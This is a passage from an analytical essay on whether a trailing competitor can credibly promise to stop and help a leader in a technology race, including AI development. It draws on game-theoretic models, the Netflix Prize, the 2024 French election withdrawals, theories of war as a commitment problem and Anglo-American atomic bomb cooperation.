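If two firms both own the new technology and sell nearly identical products, they will compete away much of the profit, so sharing reduces the total prize. In the running example, the bargain would fail if sharing reduced the prize by more than 11 per cent. Brunner and colleagues find that when competition is this intense and money is easy to borrow, a joint venture makes the invention less likely, because each firm's main reason for doing the research was to get ahead of the other. Some firms would form one anyway, since the savings on research can be worth more to them than the lost chance of success, so a deal between rivals does not prove that they have become more likely to succeed.

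The winner can also share its gains after the race by selling licences for the invention. In the same model, the prospect of licence fees leads competing firms to invest more, so a joint venture would improve the chance of success in fewer cases.

A promiser that expects a cheap licence if the leader wins gains something from the leader's victory, so the expectation works like a stake. But if the leader will license to everyone, the promiser can get its licence without stopping. A licence reserved for competitors that had stopped and helped would work like a share. In the running example, it could be worth less than half as much as a licence open to everyone and still have the same effect.

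### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own software. It also offered smaller prizes for progress, but only one team could win the million. After more than two years, several teams were close to the target but none had reached it.

In June 2009 BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three rival teams in the Netflix Prize, became the first to pass the 10 per cent improvement needed to win. The rules then gave everyone else 30 days to do better. Other leading competitors responded by merging into a team called The Ensemble, and the two teams finished with the same score to four decimal places. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos had submitted its entry about 20 minutes earlier, so its members split the prize money and The Ensemble got nothing.

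The mergers made sense because different methods made different mistakes, and averaging their predictions cancelled out some of those mistakes. A method that was slightly worse than the leader's could still improve the leader's score. If three equally good teams agree to split a prize equally, each gains as long as the merged team is more than three times as likely to win as each would have been alone. This condition was fairly easy to meet because the target was just out of every team's reach. It became even easier once the first teams had merged, since a small team that stayed on its own then had very little chance of winning.

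This is probably about as favourable a setting for agreeing on shares as one could design. The prize was a known sum of cash from an outside organiser, and the contestants could measure what each method added. The teams that merged kept working on the problem and could call themselves winners, so nobody had to shut down and leave the work to others. A company asked to hand its research to a competitor for a share of an uncertain future profit has much more to negotiate.

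### Helping one rival to block another

With three competitors, a promiser may have a reason to help the leader just so that the third competitor loses, even if the promiser gets no share and doesn't otherwise care whether the leader wins.

Suppose that a third competitor's victory would cost the promiser *b*, measured as a fraction of the prize, and that stopping and helping would reduce that competitor's chance from *r* to *r′*. Without a share, it is worth stopping and helping if

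*a*(*p′* − *p*) + *b*(*r* − *r′*) ≥ *q*

Suppose the promiser has a 10 per cent chance of winning, a rival it can tolerate has 40 per cent, and a rival it fears has 50 per cent. If the promiser drops out and helps the tolerable rival, the chances become 70 per cent for the tolerable rival and 30 per cent for the feared one. The promiser gives up 10 points of its own chance to cut the feared rival's by 20, so it should do this if that rival's victory would be at least half as bad for it as its own victory would be good. Two competitors alone would have nothing to bargain over, because one of them is certain to win and any chance one gained would be lost by the other. Here the promiser and the tolerable rival raise their combined chance from 50 to 70 per cent at the feared rival's expense.

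French parliamentary elections produce this situation in hundreds of seats at once. If nobody wins a seat outright, the top two candidates advance to a second round, along with anyone else who won votes from more than 12.5 per cent of registered voters, and whoever gets the most votes in that round wins. In the first round on 30 June 2024, the far-right National Rally and its allies led with about a third of the vote, and the BBC's *French election candidates withdraw in bid to block far right* counted just over 300 seats with three candidates still in the race. Candidates had until the following Tuesday evening to decide whether to withdraw.

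Many candidates from the left and from President Macron's centrist camp stood aside, though the two sides had little affection for each other. The BBC cited French media reports of 214 to 218 withdrawals by third-placed candidates. Gulf News' *How the far-right went from 1st to 3rd in France's election* reports that Élisabeth Borne, a former prime minister whom many on the left detested for raising the retirement age, kept her seat in Normandy after the left-wing candidate stood aside. In Amiens, the centrist candidate withdrew and also asked her supporters to vote for the left-wing François Ruffin, who overturned a seven-point deficit.

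The National Rally and its allies finished third, with 142 of the 577 seats, behind the left with 187 and the centrists with 159. The far right lost most of its two-way contests:

| National Rally's opponent or opponents in the second round | Contests | National Rally lost |
|---|---|---|
| The left | 152 | 90 (59%) |
| Macron's centrists | 128 | 105 (82%) |
| The centre-right | 39 | 32 (82%) |
| Two opponents, with National Rally ahead after the first round | 11 | 1 (9%) |

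The comparison with the three-way contests is rough. The table includes only the 11 three-way contests that the National Rally led after the first round, but it also includes two-way contests in which the party trailed. Candidates also did not withdraw at random, and many of the two-way contests would have had two candidates anyway because only two had qualified. Still, the far right would very likely have won a good number of additional seats without the withdrawals.

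They were also easier to make than the promise in a race for one prize. A third-placed candidate had little chance of winning, so *q* was small. The parties were competing for many seats at once, so a party that withdrew in one place could expect its ally to withdraw in another. This was, in effect, a share of the prize in the form of seats. Withdrawing is also a yes-or-no act that everyone can see.

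Even so, candidates in this position usually stay in. In *Expressive Voting and Its Cost*, Pons and Tricaud (2018) compared places in earlier French parliamentary and local elections where the third candidate had just passed the 12.5 per cent threshold with places where the third candidate had just missed it. Since the difference between 12.4 and 12.6 per cent is mostly luck, the two groups should otherwise be alike.

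Third candidates who stayed in took votes mainly from whichever of the top two was politically closer to them. In about a fifth of the races, this caused the closer candidate to lose, so the winner was the opponent that the third candidate's own supporters liked least.

*Expressive voting and its costs* (Pons, Tricaud and McIntyre, 2019), a policy brief on the same research, explains which third candidates drop out. A third candidate on the same side as one of the top two usually withdraws under an agreement between their parties. When the third candidate is from a different side than both, there is usually no agreement, the candidate decides alone, and very few withdraw. The 2024 pacts between the left and the centrists were an exception, although Gulf News reports that parties have regularly joined forces across the political divide against the far right since 2002. Pons and colleagues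 conclude that, without an agreement, third candidates often value competing in the second round more than influencing the result.

The inequality above has no term for the value of being in the race. Adding that value to *q* on the right-hand side would mean that even a competitor with no chance of winning needs a reason to leave. A politician might stay in for the publicity, or to avoid disappointing people who had campaigned for months. A company with investors to reassure and engineers to keep could easily have similar reasons to stay, in which case a promiser's small chance of winning is a poor guide to how willingly it will stop.

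## Does a danger shared by all competitors make stopping credible?

So far, we have assumed that competitors in a race nobody wins lose only what they spent on it. But some races can end in an accident that harms everyone, including competitors that dropped out long before. OpenAI had this kind of danger in mind when it made its promise. If continuing to race makes such an accident more likely, a trailing competitor may have reason to stop even if it gains nothing from the leader's victory.

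### How bad must the disaster be?

In the running example, nobody wins in 20 per cent of cases if the promiser keeps competing and in 10 per cent if it stops and helps. Suppose each such failure is a disaster in which each competitor loses *d* times the value of the prize. A promiser with no stake in the leader's victory and no share of the prize then expects 30 − 20*d* if it competes and −10*d* if it stops and helps.

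| Cost of disaster, as a multiple of the prize (*d*) | Promiser expects if it competes | Promiser expects if it stops and helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | −10 |
| 3 | −30 | −30 |
| 5 | −70 | −50 |

The promiser will keep its word once *d* reaches 3. Halving the chance of disaster is then worth as much to it as the 30 per cent chance of winning that it gives up. In general, it needs

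*d*(*p′* − *p* − *q*) ≥ *q*

A stake or a share lowers the level of danger, *d*, at which the promiser will stop and help. That level is 1.8 with a stake of 0.3 and 1.2 with a 20 per cent share. The danger also gives the leader more reason to pay. If *d* is 3, the leader can offer up to 78 per cent of the prize and be no worse off than in a race, compared with 44 per cent when there is no danger.

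This assumes that help makes the race safer. If help raised the leader's chance of success only to 0.8, disaster would be as likely as before, and no value of *d* would be high enough to make the promise credible. If the leader used the help to hurry, and the chance of disaster rose to 25 per cent, a worse disaster would make the promise harder to keep. Stopping without helping doesn't make the race safer either, because it raises the leader's chance of success only to 0.7, leaving a 30 per cent chance of disaster. That result comes from treating every failure as a disaster. Many failed projects harm nobody, so a real promiser should count only the dangerous failures.

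Three times the prize is also a very large loss for a company. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so if the prize is worth more than the whole company, *d* is below 1 for them as investors. It may be far higher for directors and engineers who think the disaster could kill them. Whether the danger makes the promise credible therefore depends on who will decide when the trigger comes, and on how dangerous they believe the race is at that point.

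### When precautions cost speed

The example fixes the chance of disaster in advance, but competitors can usually choose how careful to be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman with the first formal model of how competition might lead AI developers to skimp on safety. In that model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), each team chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. Teams differ in capability, but a less able team can win by taking more risks. The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster.

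The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capability. A team's safety level, *s*, is the chance that its victory would not end in disaster. Its speed is its capability minus *s*, and the faster team wins. The leader is more capable by *Δ*. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* is the enmity between them, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. A team's stake is 1 − *e*, so an enmity of 0.4 means a stake of 0.6.

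If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower will therefore try to overtake if *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*. In equilibrium the leader chooses a safety of *Δ*/*e*, or full safety if *Δ* is greater than *e*. With a lead (*Δ*) of 0.3 and an enmity (*e*) of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, it falls to 40 per cent.

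Suppose the follower promises to stop and the leader believes it. The leader then takes every precaution, which slows it down so much that the follower could win with a safety level just under 1 − *Δ*. The follower will keep its promise only if losing safely is worth more than winning at that safety level, which requires *e* to be no greater than *Δ*. But in that case the leader would have taken full precautions even without the promise, so in this two-team version the promise is credible only when it makes no difference. In a longer race, the leader could at least speed up again if it noticed the follower restarting.

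Armstrong and colleagues found that danger rises with enmity between teams. It can also rise with the number of teams, because the best team is then likely to have a smaller lead over the next. Surprisingly, danger also rises as teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows the contest is close can cut its precautions accordingly, while a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take that risk. This is a problem for a promise to stop, which can be triggered only if somebody knows how close the leader is to winning.

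### Stopping where the rival can see it

When teams choose only once, neither can stop and wait to see what the other does. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which teams can do this. These teams worry about disaster as well as about each other, unlike the firms in the 1983 patent-race model that Fudenberg co-wrote.

Two firms advance their technology at the same speed, and each continues until it decides to stop for good. At any time, a firm's profits rise with the technology it has built so far and fall with its rival's. A disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, but only while at least one firm is still advancing. The hazard rate depends only on how far the more advanced firm has got.

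A firm deciding whether to go a little further compares the proportional growth in its profits with the hazard rate. If another month would raise its profits by 5 per cent but carry an 8 per cent chance of disaster, it prefers to stop, provided that its rival won't go on without it. Fudenberg and Koh use this comparison to put limits on how far the technology will advance:

- It will go at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never left the starting line.
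- It will go no further than a firm would take it if that firm always believed, wrongly, that its rival was just about to stop.

In one of their numerical examples, the first limit is a hazard rate of about 0.43 and the second is 0.8. Competition can thus push firms to accept nearly twice the danger that a firm without serious competition would.

The upper limit follows from backward induction. A firm left alone at that limit would choose to stop, because more progress would no longer be worth the danger. A firm that stops there can therefore count on its rival to stop too. Since both prefer stopping together to going on together, neither goes further. Each firm stops out of self-interest, so no contract or punishment is necessary.

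This is encouraging for promises to stop, but the firms in the model keep earning from what they have already built, and a disaster would take those earnings away. A promiser that drops out of a winner-take-all race has no such earnings, so a disaster that destroyed only the industry's profits would not hurt it, and its *d* in the running example would be zero. The danger has to threaten something else the promiser values, such as another business or people's lives.

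The result also depends on firms stopping permanently. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could start again, threats to resume could keep a race going past the upper limit or support an earlier stop. If the technology stayed dangerous after everyone had stopped developing it, a high but constant hazard rate would not stop the race. Firms would face that danger whether or not they stopped, so only a growing danger would give them a reason to stop.

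### Slow news and lack of trust

The firms are less able to stop together if each takes time to notice that the other has stopped. During the delay, the rival keeps advancing, so the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

Racing for ever is self-enforcing only if firms are slow enough to notice that a rival has stopped, and the threshold depends on the model's parameters. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, the hazard rate is 1 per unit of time and the discount rate is 0.1. If the unit is a year, disaster arrives after one year on average if anyone keeps racing, and the average delay in noticing must be more than 15 years for racing to be self-enforcing. The threshold is this high because stopping together is worth ten years of current profits to each firm, while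 racing for ever is worth about 1.2. A firm therefore gains by stopping even if there is only a small chance that its rival will notice before disaster strikes.

With faster news, both firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second, because the second to stop keeps whatever lead it gained before it noticed that its rival had stopped. Beyond the upper limit, the race therefore becomes a war of attrition. If news is fast, this war is short because a firm gains little by holding out.

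Lack of trust does more damage. Suppose that each firm might be of a type that never stops, whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find three zones, depending on how likely each thinks it is that the other is willing to stop. In their example, with an average delay of two years, their formulas give these boundaries:

| Chance each firm gives that the other is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
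| Below about 9% | Every equilibrium ends in disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop together at once, or may race for ever |
| Above about 17% | Stopping at once is an equilibrium, and endless racing between two willing firms becomes increasingly unlikely |

If each firm believes there is a 50 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop, the probability that two willing firms race for ever is at most about 4 per cent. Firms need little trust here because the danger is so extreme, and they would need much more if it were moderate. If the hazard rate is 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas imply that every equilibrium ends in disaster unless each firm believes there is at least a 38 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop.

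In the middle zone, a firm will stop at an agreed moment if it expects the other to do the same, but it won't stop first. Stopping first, which is what a promiser undertakes to do, takes more trust. Faster news makes stopping first safer, but it also makes it less risky to break an agreement to stop together, since a firm can keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped. In the example, at a trust level of about 8 per cent, the agreement to stop together fails if the average delay in news falls below 2.3 years, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months.

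The model does not include a finish line or assistance to a rival. In the model, a firm stops in the hope that its rival will stop too, whereas a firm that has promised to stop and assist does so to let the leader finish more carefully. The results on delay and trust still apply to the leader, because it will not slow down if it doubts that the other firm has stopped or learns of it too late.

### Why the leader may be the one to wait

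Two months after *Racing to Ruin*, the same economists published a model in which firms can slow down, pause and restart. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a race in which each firm chooses its speed at every moment. Knowledge of how to keep the technology safe improves at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within the limit that this knowledge sets. Beyond the limit there is a risk of disaster, which may grow as the firm moves further past it.

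In the racing equilibrium, both firms always go at top speed. In the pacing equilibrium, when both firms are at the safe limit, they advance together, only as fast as the limit does.

Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, that its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and that safety improves at half the firms' top speed. Racing together instead of pacing together then adds 0.5 to the growth rate of each firm's profits. If the hazard rate is below 0.5, this extra growth is worth the danger, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. A firm whose rival will race regardless faces a different choice. By slowing down to the safe pace, it gives up 1 from its growth rate, so it will do this only if the hazard rate is above 1. At that point, racing stops being an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, both patterns are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on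 what the firms expect of each other. (When danger grows with distance, the hazard rate here is the constant one that would make racing equally attractive.)

If one firm is ahead, the pacing equilibrium requires the follower to race at top speed until it catches up. The leader sprints a little further if necessary, then waits for the follower, and the two advance together. Under the promise to stop and help, the follower would instead stop racing and assist the leader.

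The reversal arises because only the most advanced technology creates risk, so a follower that is still catching up wouldn't reduce the danger by stopping. Only the leader can do that, by pausing. It is willing to pause because it expects both firms to keep to the safe pace once they are level. The sooner the follower catches up, the less growth the leader gives up by waiting, so a follower that slowed down would make the leader less willing to wait. If the leader expects the follower to go on racing after catching up, waiting is less profitable than racing straight away. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, waiting would bring the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 from racing. A leader that is already far beyond the safe limit won't wait in any case.

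A leader has much more to lose by waiting in a winner-take-all race than in the model. In the model, letting the follower catch up costs the leader part of its profits, but both firms keep earning indefinitely. In a race with a finish line and a single prize, waiting would turn a likely victory into an even contest. The leader may hurry because it fears being overtaken, and the follower can remove that fear by stopping. But the follower's promise to stop does little for safety if the leader would go too fast even with nobody chasing it.

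The kind of help matters for the same reason. Engineers who speed up the leader's development push the technology further past the safe limit, but if they worked on safety instead, they could make the limit itself advance faster. That rate is fixed in the model, but Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher rate makes pacing an equilibrium in more cases. A promiser that mainly wants to avoid disaster should therefore offer help with safety before offering to speed up development.

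Firms can also hide their progress. In an extension of the model, rivals see a firm's new technology only when it is released, after a fixed lag. A firm can use the lag to speed up in secret and build a lead that its rival can never make up. Pacing fails at any lag if the danger is low, and holds at any lag if the danger is high enough. In between, it holds only if the lag is short. With the numbers above and a constant hazard rate of 0.9, pacing holds as long as the lead a firm could build in secret would raise its profits by no more than about 84 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators watch a company's internal work, which would in effect shorten the lag. Similarly, a firm that promised to stop competing could stop releasing products but keep developing them in private.

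### When stopping barely changes the danger

A shared danger deters a competitor only to the extent that the competitor's own choice affects the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a race in which that choice has no effect on the risk. Two players each decide whether to deploy a dangerous technology before the other does. If one waits, the other deploys at that moment with the same chance of disaster, and both suffer the same harm if disaster occurs. Each player therefore expects the same harm from disaster whether it waits or deploys, so the danger does not affect its decision.

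Suppose that deployment costs 10, that it is safe 80 per cent of the time, and that a disaster would cost each player 100. In Tan's formulas, players rush to deploy once the prize exceeds 12.5, even though deploying has a negative expected value until the prize reaches 37.5. If a disaster would cost each player 1,000, the threshold for rushing stays at 12.5, but the break-even prize rises to 262.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Sharing the prize can close it. When a disaster would cost each player 100, the thresholds meet if the loser receives 40 per cent of the prize.

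Tan contrasts this with the finding by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Their players choose before the race begins, while Tan's are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. Competitors who promise to stop before a race have to keep that promise during it, when they are in the position of Tan's players.

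A shared danger can favour racing or stopping, depending on who a player thinks is more careful. If a player thinks it would avoid disaster 90 per cent of the time and its rival only 80 per cent, a disaster whose harm is three times the prize's value adds 30 per cent of that value to its incentive to race. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". The same reasoning favours stopping if the promiser thinks the leader is more careful. OpenAI's promise applied only to safety-minded projects, so it covered the cases in which the risk of a shared disaster would favour stepping aside. However, a competitor that wants to continue can easily persuade itself that its rival is careless.

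In Roussel and colleagues' model, the competitors' choices affect the risk, but not equally. Two countries each choose to race or to pause. A country that pauses stays in the race but takes full precautions, which slows it down. If a country that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure they based on surveys of experts. The table applies their formulas, with their lower setting for technological uncertainty, to a winner-take-all race in which the leader would win 80 per cent of the time if both countries made the same choice.

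| Country | Pauses against a rival that pauses if catastrophe costs at least | Pauses against a rival that races if catastrophe costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.04 times the prize | 2.9 times the prize |
| Follower | 3.1 times the prize | 14.8 times the prize |

If the loss from catastrophe is three times the value of the prize, the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". In the running example, a loss of that size was just enough to make the promiser stop and help, because help halved the risk. Here, a follower that pauses while the leader races cuts its own chance of winning from 20 to 5 per cent but cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 14.2 per cent. Without a reduction in risk as large as the one in the running example, a follower has little reason to give up its chance of winning.

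*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. Every laboratory gains from arriving early but takes account of only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. In Gan's illustrative calculations, the race lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint payoff, it would last 69 months and the risk would be 6 per cent. If the prize no longer depended on speed, but the laboratories still chose separately, the risk would be 12 per cent. These figures depend heavily on another group's scenario, from which Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent, choosing the strength of competition to fit them.

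Gan finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. If one of three laboratories drops out altogether, the calculated risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53 per cent, assuming that the total danger at a given pace is the same for two laboratories as for three. Gan sets the prize at three times the value of each laboratory's other business. A laboratory that stays has a 25 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, in which case it expects to have its business plus a third of the prize. Ignoring discounting, staying is therefore worth 0.50 times the value of its business, while dropping out would be worth 0.47 times if it could keep that business. On these numbers, a share of about 2 per cent of the prize would be enough to make it leave. So when a shared danger is too small to make a competitor stop by itself,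 a very small payment can still be enough to persuade it.

None of these models includes direct help for the leader. The closest is a version of Gan's model in which every laboratory immediately publishes all its findings about capability. Nobody can then get ahead, and each laboratory's research makes the technology they all share more dangerous, so they slow down to the pace of the common rule. This works by removing the lead, whereas a promiser that gave its findings only to the leader would widen it, which might calm the race or just speed up the leader. Gan also points out that real publication is late and incomplete, and that each shortcoming restores some of the reason to race.

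### What people do when they fall behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simple race online in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and tied players split the prize.

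A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. One player's unsafe choices could not cause the other a setback, and a player who lost the race faced no setback. Players could not drop out or help each other.

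Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held up. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When two players were level and one had chosen safety, that player's odds of choosing unsafe development next were roughly 80 to 90 per cent higher if the opponent had just chosen it.

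The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safety, each step a player was behind was associated with about 30 per cent higher odds of an unsafe choice. This association was barely statistically significant in one of the two full versions of the analysis and not significant in the other. But among players who had just chosen unsafe development while their opponent chose safety, the estimates suggested that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that earlier choices affect both the state of the race and later choices, so these patterns don't establish causes.

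Still, as in Zizzo's experiment, players who fell behind showed no sign of losing interest in winning. They also had little reason to hold back, because an unsafe choice could hurt them only if it led to a win or a tie. The experiment did not include a shared disaster, which would have threatened them even if they lost.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with seven language models in place of people and added versions with three to five players. The models had no common response to falling behind. Even models with similar overall rates of unsafe choices reacted differently to their position and their opponents. In the larger races, the effect of rank also varied with the personality assigned in the instructions. The researchers had first checked whether the models understood the game, and found that models that recalled the rules well were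 sometimes poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. Some models changed their choices when given correct arithmetic or relabelled answers, although the rules were the same.

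## Will the winner keep its side of the bargain?

A share of the prize can make it worthwhile for a promiser to stop and help, but only if the leader hands it over. The promiser has to help during the race, while the leader has no prize to share until it has won, and by then it already has everything else it wanted from the deal. In the running example, giving the promiser a 40 per cent share leaves the winner with 60 instead of 100. The winner therefore has a commitment problem too, and the promiser has to take it into account before agreeing.

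### How much doubt can the deal survive?

A promiser with no stake in the leader's victory expects 30 from racing on and 36 from stopping and helping, if it is certain to receive its 40 per cent. A chance of default reduces the 36 in proportion. If that chance is one in six, stopping and helping is also worth 30, and if it is any higher, the promiser does better to keep racing. In general, such a promiser does at least as well by stopping and helping if the chance of default is at most 1 − *q*/(*sp′*).

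| Share the leader promises | Highest tolerable chance of default, no stake | Highest tolerable chance of default, stake of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Refuses even if payment is certain | 0% |
| 33% | 0% | 40% |
| 40% | 17% | 50% |
| 44% | 25% | 55% |

A promiser that cares about the leader's success can accept much more doubt about whether the leader will keep its side of the bargain, because it gains something from the leader's victory either way.

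The leader can't solve the problem by offering a larger share. A leader that intends to pay gains nothing from the deal once the share reaches 44 per cent, and for a promiser with no stake, that share makes up for at most a one-in-four chance of default. A leader that intends to cheat can offer 60 or 90 per cent because it won't be paying, so an unusually generous offer is not very reassuring.

### Why a stronger party can't bind itself

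Political scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to explain wars. War is so destructive that there is nearly always some division of a disputed territory that both sides would prefer to fighting over it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that states may fight anyway if one of them is growing stronger:

- Both states know that the rising state will have a better chance of winning a war next year than it has now.
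- Once it is stronger, it will demand more, and the declining state will have to give in because fighting will have become a worse option.
- The rising state would like to avoid a war now by promising to be moderate later, but no court or police force can hold it to that.
- The most it can do is to concede everything today. If that is worth less to the declining state than what it stands to lose later, the declining state attacks while it still can.

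This can happen even if neither state misjudges the other or is especially greedy. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept rather than an attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a bargain fails if the increase in what one side can secure by force is larger than the amount the two sides save by not fighting. Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of what two states are fighting over, and that the declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning now but will have only 30 per cent next year. Fighting now is worth 56 per cent of the original benefits to it. Next year the rising state will be able to get 56 per cent by fighting, so it will insist on at least that much and leave the declining state at most 44. If the states care mostly about the long run, the declining state fights now. If its chance of winning were going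 to fall only to 50 per cent, the rising state would settle for 40, leaving it 60, and there would be no war. With this much destruction, the declining state fights if its chance of winning will fall by more than 25 percentage points.

In a race, the equivalent of fighting is to keep racing. The leader in the running example expects 50 if both race, but once it has the promiser's help, it expects 90 if it pays nothing. This gain of 40 exceeds the 10 that cooperation creates for the two to divide, so the bargain fails Powell's test.

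The promiser also causes this shift itself by helping. Fearon describes a similar problem when states bargain over land that is a source of military strength. The Winter War followed Finland's refusal in 1939 to give up some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the advantage to press for more.

Powell finds the same mechanism inside countries, in the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson on revolutions and coups. They consider a rich elite that holds power and a poor majority that can threaten a revolution only now and then, for example during a slump. While the threat lasts, the elite would gladly promise to pay higher taxes for years. The majority knows that the threat will pass and that the elite could then cut the taxes again, so it doesn't believe the promise. The elite can give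 it the vote instead. The majority can then set the taxes itself, and no longer depends on the elite's goodwill. (Democracy has the same problem in reverse. A majority that has just won the vote can't promise the rich that it will keep taxes low, which may tempt them to stage a coup.)

### Britain and the American bomb

Britain was an early leader in the race for an atomic bomb. It fell behind, put its effort into the American project, and relied on promises about what would happen afterwards.

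In the spring of 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make an extremely efficient explosive. By September 1941 Prime Minister Winston Churchill had accepted his advisers' recommendation to build a bomb as fast as possible. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, no state had decided to do so before. American research was less urgent and less organised at the time. When President Roosevelt proposed a joint project that autumn, the British, who thought they were ahead, showed no enthusiasm. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had already warned him that whoever owned a uranium plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Cherwell wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy."

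A year later the positions had reversed. The United States had entered the war and was spending about twenty times as much as Britain on research for the bomb, while Britain didn't have the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called Britain's pioneering research "a dwindling asset". Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, reckoned that the United States was doing ninety per cent of the work, and the Americans cut back what they shared.

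Churchill and Roosevelt ended the standoff in Quebec in August 1943. Britain gave up on building its own bomb during the war and sent many of its best scientists to America, under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. The text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) shows what it was promised in return:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent.
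- Three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would sit on a Combined Policy Committee, which would agree the programme of work and allocate scarce materials.
- Scientists working on the same problems would exchange information fully, but exchanges about large plants would depend on what the project needed.
- The president would decide what commercial benefits Britain could have after the war.

On that last point, Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered fair and just. This was a very weak claim to a share of the prize, because it let the winner decide the amount.

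Britain got a stronger promise in September 1944, when Churchill and Roosevelt met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park. They agreed that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after the defeat of Japan until both countries chose to end it. Brown writes that Roosevelt never told any member of his government about this agreement. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill told him that an officer had flown out with a photograph of it.

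Britain consented to the use of the bomb against Japan in July 1945, so the consent clause worked at least once. In November the new leaders, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum with Canada that called for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. They soon disagreed about what that phrase meant. In Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*, Attlee argues that it had to mean at least a full exchange of information and a fair division of materials. According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department official Arneson, Attlee also complained to Truman that Britain had voluntarily given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to help in resuming it. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. He said that nobody had told him it meant helping Britain build a plutonium plant,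 and that he hadn't signed it with that understanding.

Congress then settled the matter by passing the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, without knowing of the Quebec Agreement. Anyone who passed on restricted atomic data, civilian or military, could now face the death penalty. In January 1947 Attlee's government secretly decided to build its own bomb. That June the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the American ambassador that people in London felt the United States had not kept to the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements (Douglas 1947, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*).

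Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans wanted. The two countries had split new ore equally since July 1946, and by 1947 stocks were piling up in Britain while the American programme ran short. The Americans reopened talks, and a new agreement in January 1948 gave the United States most of the ore. Britain lost the Quebec Agreement, including its right to be asked before the bomb was used, and got an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson conceded that the Americans had been more restrictive in this exchange than the British would have liked. When Britain pressed for complete collaboration in 1949, Brown notes, the Americans had already achieved what they wanted from the 1948 deal. So Britain had, for a second time, given up something valuable for a vague promise. In February 1950 the exposure of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team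 at Los Alamos, as a Soviet spy ended what hope of collaboration was left.

The United States resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain when it had a reason to want it. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which left the American defence establishment feeling vulnerable. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to President Eisenhower suggesting that they pool their efforts. The two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958 and began exchanging nuclear technology again.

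### Why did the Americans stop sharing?

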